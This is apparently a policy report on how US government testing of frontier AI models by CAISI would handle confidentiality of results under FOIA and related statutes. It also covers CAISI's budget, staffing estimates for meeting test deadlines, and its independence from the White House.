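Exemption 5 protects advice and drafts that pass within or between agencies before a decision. CAISI's recommendation to the Department of Labor could qualify, though agencies usually have to release the facts in such a document. A final verdict under a pass-fail condition would not qualify, because it would be the decision itself. Sending the report to Tamarack would also weaken the claim to the exemption, since the company is not an agency. The exemption also includes a qualified privilege for commercial information that the government generates while awarding a contract. That could keep test results private while the department compares offers, but probably not after the award.

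### Contract documents

Exemption 3 covers records that other statutes require agencies to keep secret. One such statute, 41 U.S.C. 4702, bars a civilian agency from releasing a proposal that a contractor submitted in response to a competitive solicitation, unless the agency makes the proposal part of the contract. If the cloud company describes Tamarack's safeguards in its offer to the Department of Labor, the description may become available to requesters only if the company wins. The statute does not cover what Tamarack sends to CAISI, because that is not a proposal.

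The price the government pays is usually hard to keep secret. Some other contract terms are too, because a federal court in New York held in 2016 that terms the government had negotiated and agreed to were not information obtained from the contractor. That ruling would help someone requesting CAISI's unpublished testing agreements. But a judge in Washington treated a negotiated royalty rate as information that came from the company, so details specific to one developer might stay hidden.

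### How a developer can block a release

The Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1905) makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's confidential business information without legal authority. Offenders face up to a year in prison and must be removed from their jobs. FOIA's exemptions normally allow an agency to withhold records but do not require it to. The D.C. Circuit, however, held that the Act forbids the release of anything Exemption 4 covers. The Department of Justice now considers that less certain, because *Argus Leader* widened the exemption, which may now cover information the Act does not. The Act also does not, on its face, apply to most contractors' employees, which would matter if CAISI used outside research centers as assessors.

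Executive Order 12600 of 1987 generally requires an agency to notify a company before releasing information that may be confidential, and to consider its objections. If the agency still decides to release the information, the company can ask a court to review the decision under the Administrative Procedure Act. The Supreme Court allowed this in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), where the carmaker, a defense contractor, tried to stop the release of reports on its hiring of women and minorities. The Court also held that neither FOIA nor the Trade Secrets Act gives a company a right to sue. In such a review, the judge normally relies on the agency's record and gives its reasoning some deference. The standard is more favorable to a requester who sues for records, because the judge decides the question afresh and the agency has to prove that an exemption applies.

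### Cooperative research agreements

A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) lets a federal laboratory and an outside partner do research together. Its secrecy rules, in 15 U.S.C. 3710a, would close much of the gap that the hearing-aid case exposes. The laboratory may not disclose confidential business information it gets from the partner, with no time limit. It may also protect results of the joint research for up to five years if they would have been confidential had they come from the partner. CAISI could use that power to withhold Tamarack's scores, even though its own staff produced them, for longer than most models stay on the market.

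CAISI has not published its agreements with developers, so outsiders cannot tell whether these rules apply to them. A testing condition could require each developer to sign a CRADA with CAISI. The contract clause itself could not serve as the CRADA, because the law excludes procurement contracts from the definition. A requester might also argue that a routine compliance test is not research. The five-year protection is optional, so Tamarack would want CAISI to commit to it in the agreement.

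### A journalist's request

Suppose a reporter hears about the February finding and, on February 8, 2027, asks NIST for CAISI's report on Tamarack's unreleased model. FOIA gives the agency 20 working days to respond, until March 9, and ten more in unusual circumstances. Tamarack releases the model on March 1. Agencies often take much longer than FOIA allows, so the model will probably be public by the time NIST decides whether to disclose the report.

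If NIST answered before the launch, it might refuse to confirm that the report exists, arguing that doing so would reveal Tamarack's plans. Courts allow this, and in 2015 a judge let the Department of Homeland Security withhold the names of companies in a pilot security program. The refusal would fail if Tamarack had already announced the test, as Altman did with Astra.

After the launch, NIST would notify Tamarack and go through the report. The first question in the Department of Justice's *Step-by-Step Guide for Determining if Commercial or Financial Information* is whether the submitter customarily keeps the information private. The table assumes that Tamarack has no CRADA.

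| Part of the report | Main ground for secrecy | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| How Tamarack trained the model | Exemption 4 | Secret |
| The weak point in Tamarack's filter | Exemption 4, because it reveals the company's design | Secret |
| CAISI's test questions | Exemption 1, if officials classified them | Uncertain if unclassified |
| The number of networks the model broke into | Exemption 4, weakly | Probably public |
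| CAISI's advice to the Department of Labor | Exemption 5 | Partly secret |

Tamarack would object to releasing the number of networks, and might sue if NIST overruled it. If NIST agreed with Tamarack, the reporter could appeal within the agency and then go to court. She would have a fair argument for releasing the score but little chance of getting the rest. In the Boeing case, the court presumed that the FAA had released everything it could separate from the exempt material, and the requesters had no evidence to the contrary. Under a CRADA, NIST could probably withhold the score as well.

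### Other ways out, and testing without handing over data

FOIA exemptions do not stop Congress from asking for the report. Nor do they bind the British institute, which is subject to its own country's information law when it runs a joint test. Sharing within the US government also creates more copies. NIST's agreement with GSA brings CAISI's work into purchasing, and a reporter could send the same request to GSA. Agencies usually consult the one that wrote a record before releasing it, but each additional office with a copy could release it by mistake.

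Former staff are harder to control. A tester who joins one of Tamarack's competitors will still know which attacks worked, and because the Trade Secrets Act refers to people who are federal employees, it is unclear how far it applies to former ones. Ordinary trade secret law and a signed nondisclosure agreement would still apply. Public-records exemptions do not protect against hackers, who would find the reduced-safeguard version of a model more useful than the report about it.

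CAISI can lower all these risks by holding less of developers' information. Its work with the nonprofit OpenMined on confidential evaluation could help. The two signed a CRADA for that work in March 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026).

OpenMined's software, PySyft, can run a test inside secure enclaves, sealed parts of a processor whose contents even the computer's owner should be unable to read. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an early trial with Anthropic and the British institute, which ran on Nvidia H100 chips and used an open-source model in place of Anthropic's own. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes later tests of Google's proprietary Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in which the auditing group AVERI and then Singapore's AI safety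 institute used unreleased questions. Neither tester could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers.

This is OpenMined's account of its own product. The test ran on Google's cloud, so the testers had to trust the enclave to keep Google out. The test also used a small model and a set of prompts. CAISI's cyber tests would be harder to run this way, because in them an agent works through a simulated network for hours and testers read the records afterward.

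The method would protect model weights considerably, because CAISI could run a model without ever holding a copy that someone could request or steal. It would give less protection to the score, which CAISI would still record. It could also cause trouble under a pass-fail condition, since Tamarack could not check a failing result against questions it was not allowed to see. An independent reviewer with access to the questions and answers would have to check the result for the company.

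## Statutes that shield information held by the government

The reporter who asked for CAISI's report on Tamarack's model had a fair chance of getting the score, because no FOIA exemption clearly covers a result that the government's own testers produced. Congress could settle the question with a statutory shield, a law that expressly bars disclosure of a defined class of information. Agencies withhold shielded records under FOIA's Exemption 3, and a shield enacted since 2009 must specifically cite that exemption to qualify. An executive order cannot create a shield, so the nondisclosure terms promised in Executive Order 14409 offer weaker protection than a statute would.

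### Critical infrastructure information

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress wanted the companies that run power grids, pipelines and telephone networks to tell the government where they were vulnerable. President Bush proposed a FOIA exemption for information about infrastructure vulnerabilities. A House committee widened the exemption to cover a new category, critical infrastructure information, and added some protections that industry wanted, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003).

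Under the resulting law, now in the U.S. Code (2024) at 6 U.S.C. 671 to 674, a company marks a document with a statement that it is submitting the information voluntarily and expects protection. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) may not then release the document under FOIA. If the company acted in good faith, neither the government nor a private plaintiff may use the document directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent. A state that receives a copy may not release it under its own records law.

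The law has several exceptions. Congressional committees and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) can see the information, and officials can use it in a criminal case. The government can warn the public of a threat if it hides the source and any proprietary details. Anyone who learns the same facts another way may use them freely. The company cannot sue under the law if an official breaks these rules.

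### Cyber threat information

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 ("the 2015 Act") covers information about signs of a cyberattack, such as a malicious website or a new hacking technique, and about defenses against attacks. Companies that share this information are protected from lawsuits and antitrust claims, and the information is exempt from federal and state disclosure laws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). Under the U.S. Code, governments generally may not use the shared information to regulate.

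The 2015 Act's protections have lapsed twice, from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and from January 31 to February 3, 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). They will expire again on December 11, 2026, unless Congress acts. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has blocked a long renewal because he wants it to limit how officials can pressure social media companies. The House defense bill would extend the 2015 Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI, but the Senate failed by a vote of 50 to 46 in July to begin debate on its own version, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026).

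Industry associations told House leaders in July that the administration considers Gold Eagle, the Treasury Department's new AI clearinghouse for finding and patching software flaws, "fundamentally at risk" without the 2015 Act, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

Under the U.S. Code, nothing in the 2015 Act permits an agency to condition a contract award on the company's supplying a threat indicator. Like section 3(c) of Trump's order, this provision withholds authority but prohibits nothing, so it would not block a testing condition based on the Procurement Act. A model's test score is also not normally a threat indicator. Opponents could still cite the provision as evidence that Congress did not want purchasing power used to extract security information.

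### Aviation, chemical plants and consumer products

Under 49 U.S.C. 40123, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may not disclose voluntarily provided safety or security information if its administrator finds that disclosure is likely to discourage others from providing that type of information, that the information helps the FAA do its job, and that secrecy is consistent with safety. The same rule applies to any agency that gets the information from the FAA.

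The chemical facility security program required high-risk plants to give DHS assessments of their weaknesses and plans for fixing them. Congress exempted these records from FOIA even though submission was mandatory, while letting officials share them with state and local governments and emergency responders. Congress let the program's authority expire in July 2023.

Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act delays disclosure instead of banning it. Before the Consumer Product Safety Commission publishes information that identifies a manufacturer, it must normally give the company 15 days' notice and a chance to comment. It must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate and the disclosure fair. A company that still objects can sue to stop the release. The Supreme Court held in *Consumer Product Safety Commission v. GTE Sylvania* (1980) that these requirements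 also apply to FOIA requests. Reports that companies must file about their own defective products get stronger protection and usually stay secret until the commission takes formal action, reaches a settlement or finds that public safety requires disclosure.

Section 6(b) is a useful model for AI because it also covers the commission's own findings. Under a similar rule, CAISI would not have to argue over whether a score it produced was "obtained from a person".

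| Law | Must submission be voluntary? | Limits on use against the company | Penalty for a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure law, 2002 | Yes | No direct use in civil lawsuits without consent | Up to a year in prison, and dismissal |
| 2015 Act | Yes | No use to regulate, with an exception | Sanctions set by agencies |
| Aviation safety data | Yes | None in the section, though a separate FAA rule limits enforcement based on flight data from airlines' monitoring programs | None in the section |
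| Chemical facility security | No | Treated as classified information in enforcement cases | Civil penalties and discipline under DHS rules |
| Consumer products, section 6(b) | No | None on enforcement | None in the section, but the commission must retract inaccurate statements |

### Whether companies shared more

The 2015 Act offers the best evidence on this question because Congress has twice let it lapse. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, wrote in 2026 that the Act had "demonstrably strengthened" the country's cyber defenses. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) linked it to a better response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone networks. Both accounts describe a decade in which sharing grew, but many other things changed in those years, including the number of attacks. GAO found that the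 agencies had written the required procedures, but this does not establish that companies sent the agencies more information.

The lapses did little visible damage. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) judged that the first one had a limited effect on sharing. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he had not seen "too much change". But he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations from starting to share or sharing more.

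Short lapses are a weak test, since companies expected a renewal and Congress made the February renewal retroactive. But Daniel's distinction is plausible, and it fits AI testing. Five large developers already give CAISI their models without a shield written for that purpose, so a new one would probably not change whether they take part. It might change what they hand over, such as internal records, or persuade a developer that has stayed out to join.

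Protection from public-records requests may also fail to address some companies' concerns. GAO reported on November 20 that experts considered uncertainty over liability a key reason for reluctance to share information about AI tools, according to Bureaucracy Times. A company that fears lawsuits from injured customers needs a limit on how its disclosures can be used in court.

### When a contract requires the submission

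If Tamarack put the statement from the 2002 law on its January 16 submission, it would have no effect, because the law protects only submissions to DHS and CAISI is part of the Commerce Department. The cyber program under Executive Order 14409 comes closer to being covered, since CISA, which is part of DHS, helps run it. But a testing condition would cause problems even there.

Under the U.S. Code, a submission is voluntary if DHS did not use "legal authority to compel" it. Tamarack could argue that nobody compelled it, because it was free to give up its federal customers. The D.C. Circuit accepted that argument in Kahn, though the Fifth Circuit was skeptical of similar reasoning in the vaccine case. If Tamarack also sued to overturn the testing condition, it would want to call the condition mandatory in that suit, even though it would have to call it voluntary to keep its documents secret.

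The definition also excludes information that a company submits, or an agency relies on, as a basis for "licensing or permitting determinations, or during regulatory proceedings". ARI's "greenlight for release" looks like a license, much more so than a certificate confirming that CAISI received a model. The pass-fail condition is therefore most likely to fall outside the shield, and it is also the condition under which a leaked result would hurt a company most.

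Submitting information under the 2002 law also does not satisfy a separate legal requirement to submit it. If a statute or regulation imposed the testing duty, Tamarack would therefore have to submit the material again without the protection. The FAA's shield is similarly limited because it covers only "voluntarily-provided" information.

Congress can avoid the problem by statute. In the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, it required companies in critical sectors to report serious cyber incidents, generally within 72 hours, and exempted both required and voluntary reports from FOIA, according to the U.S. Code. Nobody yet knows whether companies will report candidly under the act, because the final rule was still at the White House in mid-November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White* (2026). In the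 2015 Act, Congress took a simpler approach to information shared with state and local governments, which is "deemed voluntarily shared", according to the U.S. Code.

### What a shield for AI testing would have to say

The wording below is an illustration that combines parts of these laws, and no bill contains it.

*Records that a developer gives CAISI for testing, and any CAISI record to the extent that it would reveal them, are exempt from disclosure under section 552(b)(3) of title 5, whether the developer submitted them voluntarily or because a law or contract required it. CAISI's test results are exempt until 28 days after the model's public release. This section does not limit disclosure to Congress, the Government Accountability Office or an inspector general, disclosures that whistleblower laws protect, or warnings about a serious threat to safety.*

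The sample's first sentence solves the voluntary-submission problem. The second separates the company's secrets, such as its training methods, from the government's findings, which buyers have more reason to see. The sample leaves several other matters for drafters to decide.

The hardest question is whether officials may use a finding against the developer. The Great American AI Act draft has a bar on regulatory use that resembles the 2015 Act's. That bar would suit a condition that requires only access, but it would make a pass-fail condition very hard to run. A narrower rule could let agencies use findings to choose what they buy, and let other officials use them only in an emergency. ARI's August blueprint sensibly adds that no developer should face a penalty for a truthful disclosure alone, although a knowingly false one would bring penalties.

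**Congress.** Each committee with authority over AI should be able to get the records. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes incoming chairs' promises to investigate several subjects, including AI companies. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in legislative proceedings, so no shield can guarantee that a finding stays secret once a committee has it. Developers would have to accept that risk, because without an exception for Congress, CAISI could hide its own mistakes from the body that funds it.

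The Department of Labor, the NSA and outside research centers might all receive test data. The shield should still apply when they hold the data, as the FAA's does when other agencies hold its data. The penalty for leaks should also apply to contractors' employees, whom the Trade Secrets Act mostly does not cover.

**Warnings.** If CAISI learned during testing that Tamarack's model could exploit a flaw in common hospital software, it could warn hospitals without naming Tamarack. Once the model was on sale, a useful warning might have to name it. Section 6(b), which gives the company notice and a chance to reply, could serve as a model, but its 15 days is too long when attackers are already using the flaw. In an emergency, one day's notice might be enough.

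The 2015 Act continues to protect information that companies shared before it lapsed. A statute shielding AI developers' information needs the same provision if it has an end date, because developers would otherwise stop submitting sensitive material as that date approached.

The Risk Evaluation Act has none of these provisions. ARI's blueprint calls for FOIA protection of trade secrets and for security controls that match the sensitivity of the filings, but leaves the wording to Congress.

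### The case for publication

A shield statute could also hide how the government uses its power. On September 9, 2026, ARI (2026) and 27 other groups asked Trump to release the framework for reviewing frontier models under his June order. The signers included Americans for Prosperity, a free-market group, and Public Citizen, a consumer group, which are often on opposite sides. They argued that early access to models gives the government power to restrict the public's access, so it has a duty to disclose the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operating details. They also warned that sharing the framework with only the largest companies puts smaller and open-source labs at a disadvantage, and said that Congress needs the framework to write a law.

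The point about restricting access is overstated if judged by the order alone, which disclaims any licensing power, but the Fable 5 directive makes it more persuasive. The letter also concedes that officials may have good reasons to withhold some portions for confidentiality or national security. It requests the rules of the review, not each model's results, so the government could grant the whole request and still keep Tamarack's score secret.

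Publishing results needs a separate justification. A hospital choosing between two models would benefit from knowing which one attackers hijack more easily. Outsiders could also check whether CAISI treats companies alike, which matters more if a company can lose its federal customers over a result. But a detailed report can help attackers, and a developer that expects bad publicity has less reason to point out its model's weaknesses. These objections apply mainly to attack methods and to reports published before the developer has fixed the problem.

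Delaying publication until after launch deals with much of this. If CAISI took four weeks after launch, as it did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, it would publish a summary of its tests on Tamarack's model by March 29, 2027. With 15 days' notice, the company would see a draft by March 14 and could point out errors and any details that would help an attacker.

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed another compromise for reports on how far developers have automated their own research. Companies would file the reports confidentially every quarter, with public summaries only of the part on safety, evaluation and oversight. The government would publish combined figures in an annual report. Combined figures work less well for model tests, because so few companies build frontier models. If CAISI reported that one of the two models it tested in a month had failed, competitors could probably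 work out which. An annual total covering 20 models would reveal much less, but would be of little use to a buyer.

Congress could instead protect companies from the consequences of a finding and let more of the facts be public. The ROOT CAUSE Act, a House bill, would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. The board would have no regulatory power, and its findings could not be the basis for civil or criminal liability, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. A similar rule for CAISI would make publication less threatening to developers, but it could prevent people harmed by a model from using important evidence.

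Whatever the compromise, the statute should require CAISI to publish its assessments by a fixed date. A law that only allowed publication would not have prevented the White House from telling CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing them.

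## CAISI's staff, budget and independence

Under the sample clause, a developer can sell a model with only a receipt if CAISI misses its 30-day deadline. How often CAISI missed the deadline would depend on how many people it could assign to a test. If contracts depended on the test results, it would also matter who directed the testers.

### What CAISI has to spend

CAISI's annual budget has been reported as both $10 million and $15 million because the higher figure includes a separate federal technology award. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) gave the lower figure in November, and Sexton gave the higher one in August. Congress provided $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. In July 2024 the center also won $10 million from the Technology Modernization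 Fund, a federal pool for upgrading agencies' technology. The Institute for Progress, the think tank whose figure Sexton used, describes that award as a loan spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. Adding half of it each year to the $10 million from Congress gives $15 million.

Fiscal 2026 ended on September 30, so unless CAISI saved some of the loan, the Associated Press figure is now the better guide. Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI in fiscal 2026, including "up to" $10 million for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ.

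For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $27 million for CAISI: an $11 million base and $16 million for faster testing of frontier models and more work on Chinese ones. The $16 million is the only program increase in NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, which would cut the agency's total budget from $1.85 billion to $854 million. Congress has not settled CAISI's 2027 funding. The House bill gives NIST's research programs $725 million, about $119 million less than in 2026, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still releasing its 2027 bills on November 12. Stopgap funding normally holds programs at the previous year's rate, so CAISI will probably have to wait for any increase.

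CAISI's headcount is hard to establish because NIST's budget table groups all of the agency's AI work together, with 93 positions and the equivalent of 82 full-time staff in 2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports only that the UK AI Security Institute has more than three times as many people as CAISI.

The budget allows a rough estimate. The Institute for Progress puts the full cost of an employee at about $350,000 a year. It adds 10 percent for overhead, then 18 percent for contractors and computing:

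$350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ $454,000 per person

At that rate, $10 million pays for about 22 people and $15 million for about 33. The 34 new positions in the 2027 request would at least double the staff.

The British institute is much larger than CAISI. The Associated Press put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the institute's, while Transformer put the institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's with the loan counted. Both estimates imply that Britain spends $80 million to $90 million a year. The Institute for Progress calculated that the United States would have to spend $850 million to spend the same share of its government budget as Britain does. That comparison is weak because the cost of testing a model doesn't depend on the size of the government.

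### What a larger CAISI would cost

The Institute for Progress published its cost estimate in May 2026. It listed the jobs that the AI Action Plan and the commerce secretary had given CAISI and grouped them into four kinds of work. It estimated the staff needed for each kind by talking to people at leading evaluation organizations and comparing the results with staffing at similar bodies, including the British institute. The table shows its estimate for a CAISI that could do all of these jobs.

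| Work | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry | $10.2 million |
| Support staff, overhead, contractors and computing | About $32 million |
| Total | $84 million |

By the arithmetic above, $84 million would support roughly 185 people. A "limited" version at $26 million, or about 57 people, would cover the core tests on new American and foreign models but drop many secondary tasks. The 2027 request is close to that version.

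Two of the institute's assumptions probably make the total too low. It expects a finished set of tests to last many years before needing major changes, although some of CAISI's science and mathematics tests already barely separate the leading models. It also allows only 8 percent for computing, which may not be enough when a single run on a cyber range may use 100 million tokens. The estimate covers CAISI's present duties, but a testing condition would add deadlines, appeals and paperwork.

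Others have asked for about $100 million a year. Sexton wants at least that much, citing the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, and the Great American AI Act draft. Both give the same figure, so Sexton's is not an independent estimate. Representative Obernolte, a sponsor of the draft, told a House hearing in July that CAISI would need "closer to $100 million", though he acknowledged that nobody could yet know exactly how much. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged CAISI with high-security computing facilities, costing $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up.

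Obernolte's H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, has moved furthest but offers much less. It would write CAISI into law and authorize $20 million a year. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June. FedScoop reported that Obernolte offered an amendment raising the figure to $100 million and withdrew it because the right amount was uncertain. Transformer's sources blamed a procedural rule that held the committee to a $20 million ceiling. The bill will expire with this Congress if it isn't enacted, and even if it is, appropriators would still have to provide the money.

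### How many tests CAISI could run

No official figure exists for the staff time a frontier test takes, so the estimate below assumes 20 person-weeks to test one model in one risk domain, such as cyberattacks. That covers setting up the model, finding the tools that bring out its best performance, running the tests and writing the report. It also covers reading the test records, which the Institute for Progress says can run to hundreds of pages, to check whether the model really solved a problem or failed because the question was flawed.

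Suppose the condition covers eight developers: the five with testing agreements, Amazon, Meta and one newcomer. If each has four major releases a year, then:

- 8 developers × 4 releases = 32 models
- 32 models × 20 person-weeks = 640 person-weeks
- 640 person-weeks ÷ 46 working weeks ≈ 14 full-time evaluators

The next table changes one assumption at a time and prices the staff at $454,000 each.

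| Assumption | Models a year | Person-weeks | Evaluators | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case, one domain | 32 | 640 | 14 | $6.3 million |
| Only the five developers with agreements | 20 | 400 | 9 | $4.0 million |
| 10 person-weeks per test | 32 | 320 | 7 | $3.2 million |
| Two domains, such as cyber and biology | 32 | 1,280 | 28 | $12.6 million |
| Four domains | 32 | 2,560 | 56 | $25.3 million |

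CAISI's 22 to 33 people also write standards, study Chinese models, design new tests and help GSA evaluate the tools that agencies buy. In the Institute for Progress breakdown, monitoring and running evaluations account for about 26 percent of the cost of the four kinds of work. If CAISI divides its staff the same way, it has six to nine people for monitoring and running evaluations, while a single domain would require 14 evaluators. Seven evaluators could test 16 of the 32 models in one domain, and the other 16 would go on sale with receipts but untested in that domain.

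CAISI's record suggests that the assumed 20 person-weeks per evaluation is at least plausible. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about 24 a year since its first agreements, which would have occupied about ten people at 20 person-weeks each. But CAISI has not said how thorough those evaluations were, and a quick check of a released model could take a tenth as long as a full test of an unreleased one.

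The 30-day window further raises the number of evaluators needed, because they cannot spread the work evenly over the year. Fitting 20 person-weeks into 30 days takes nearly five people working on nothing else. With 32 submissions a year, an average of 2.6 models would be under test at any time, and 14 evaluators could handle three at once. If submissions arrived at random, four or more would overlap about 27 percent of the time, and more often if competitors launched together. CAISI would need about 23 evaluators per domain to handle five at once, which would be enough about 95 percent of the time. Staffing two domains at that level would cost about $21 million a year, slightly more than H.R. 9363 would authorize for everything CAISI does.

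If Congress did not provide that money, other agencies could supply some of it. The Institute for Progress notes that they can buy evaluation work from CAISI under the Economy Act, so GSA could pay for tests of the models it offers, though the institute regards this as a stopgap. Developers could also pay. One test in one domain would cost about $200,000 on these assumptions, a trivial amount for a company with billions in monthly revenue, but Congress would have to decide whether CAISI could keep the fee.

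More money alone would not solve the hiring problem. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told the July hearing that CAISI would benefit from more resources but that the experts it needs could easily earn more at private companies. He wants them to come for "tours of duty", which would bring in current knowledge but would also mean that testers regularly left for the companies whose models they had just examined.

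### Leadership and publication in 2026

CAISI had three leaders between April and July. The Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, in April, and the White House had him removed four days later. Transformer attributed this partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, had worked at the Energy Department during Trump's first term. Fall resigned after about three months, and the Commerce Department confirmed his departure on July 20 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reported that the department gave no reason.

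Arvind Raman became acting head of CAISI weeks after the Senate confirmed him as director of NIST, and he still held both jobs in November. The technical staff have changed less than the management. In July, Transformer still listed Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI, as CAISI's head of AI safety.

CAISI also became less visible. In May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website describing the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation. In June the White House ordered a halt in publishing. This mainly left buyers without information about American products, which agencies mostly use, because the two model assessments that still came out in July were both of Chinese models. The halt continued after Congress's questions in August, and in November the Associated Press still described the center as having stopped publishing its research.

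Transformer argued that CAISI had been sidelined on decisions too. Its staff appear to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June export directive, yet senior officials and business leaders with access to the President had more influence on the decision. Transformer also noted that the safety reports OpenAI and Anthropic published with their models this summer list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. The difference is suggestive, but developers choose what to include, and CAISI's most sensitive findings may be classified.

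### The move toward the White House

On October 12, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage the center six months earlier, according to the account relayed by CNA. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions are made. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

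This arrangement has limited consequences for a developer while testing is voluntary, because it loses no sales over a skewed report, but under a pass-fail condition it could lose every federal customer. The officials overseeing the testers would also have other business with the companies, as Cairncross's office did when it made the September request about the British institute. If CAISI failed an Anthropic model next spring, the company would say that the White House had ordered the result, and CAISI could not easily prove otherwise after losing a director over his ties to the company. There would be as much reason to doubt a passing result for a favored developer.

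A developer could also cite the testers' reporting line in a lawsuit. Judge Lin has already found that one of the Pentagon's designations punished Anthropic for its public statements, and a court would be more likely to suspect a similar motive behind a failing grade if the testers took instructions from the President's aides.

Even an access-only condition gives officials some discretion. They could test one company's model on time and leave another's until the last week, or decide that one company's update was material and a rival's was not. The receipt in the sample clause protects developers from delay but not from uneven treatment of updates.

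Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was framing model safety as a national security matter that calls for executive discretion and secrecy. He wants the decisions "explained and rationalized in the public eye". Sexton sees the same danger in any system that gives the executive branch authority over releases, whichever party holds the White House.

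The argument for placing CAISI closer to the President is that the center has had some independence and it did not help. Its evaluations seem to have had little effect on the Fable 5 decision. Some people told the Associated Press that being closer to the President could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Britain's example offers some support. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer of Britain's institute, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and Transformer judged that the institute has more influence across government than CAISI does.

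But the British institute has no direct regulatory powers, and its findings do not decide who may sell to the government. A body that rules on companies' eligibility needs more distance from political leaders than an adviser does, because an adviser's closeness to them does little harm to anyone else. CAISI's funding is also uncertain, because Congress appropriates it and the incoming Democratic majorities may hesitate to expand a unit that takes direction from Trump's aides.

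Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* recommends that Congress empower CAISI to advise senior officials directly, which would let its staff brief the President's aides without taking instructions on what to find. A testing condition could also require the technical staff to sign each report and CAISI to log any outside request to change one, and let the developer and Congress see the log.

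H.R. 9363 would order a study of moving CAISI out of NIST, and Transformer reported that some members of the House Science Committee have considered moving it to the Energy, Defense or State departments. They worry that the Commerce Department's mission of promoting growth could conflict with safety testing. If federal contracts depended on CAISI's tests, the Defense Department would be a poor place for it while that department is in litigation with one of the companies to be tested.

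### Who else could do the testing

**National laboratories** belong to the Energy Department, which would run the tests under Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's bill. They could take over most of the chemical, biological and nuclear testing, which CAISI cannot staff at its present size. Americans for Responsible Innovation says the laboratories also have special hiring and pay authorities. However, the department has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, and a developer whose competitor has such an agreement would want assurance that the people managing it were not running the tests.

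The Federation of American Scientists favors federally funded research centers for the cyber program, naming MIT Lincoln Laboratory and parts of MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centers do not need developers' money, but they depend on their sponsor. For the proposed assessors, that would be the Defense Department, which brings back the problem with Anthropic. The federation's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* separately proposes a center sponsored by the Commerce Department, which would avoid the Pentagon tie but take time to build.

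Private verifiers could add capacity faster, if enough qualified firms existed. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which thinks no healthy market exists today, set out a gradual handover in its August blueprint:

1. The government examines every covered developer itself.
2. The government and one accredited private verifier, chosen by the developer, both examine the developer in each risk domain.
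3. Two accredited verifiers examine it in each domain, one chosen by the developer and the other assigned by the government.

Work would shift to private verifiers only in domains where an official such as the commerce secretary certified, against fixed criteria, that there was enough private capacity. The government would always conduct some examinations itself, so that its staff could stay current and check the verifiers' results. It would also still decide whether a developer's safety plan is adequate. ARI expects the government to run short of staff hours before it runs short of expertise, which fits the estimates above. But the plan starts with the phase the government is least able to staff. ARI lists five risk domains. At 14 evaluators each, they would need 70 people, not counting the standing teams that would inspect developers' practices.

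The later phases also multiply the work, because each model would be examined twice per domain. The 32 models would then need 1,280 person-weeks in each domain. The second examination would serve as a check on the verifiers, since a marked difference between the two results would trigger a review.

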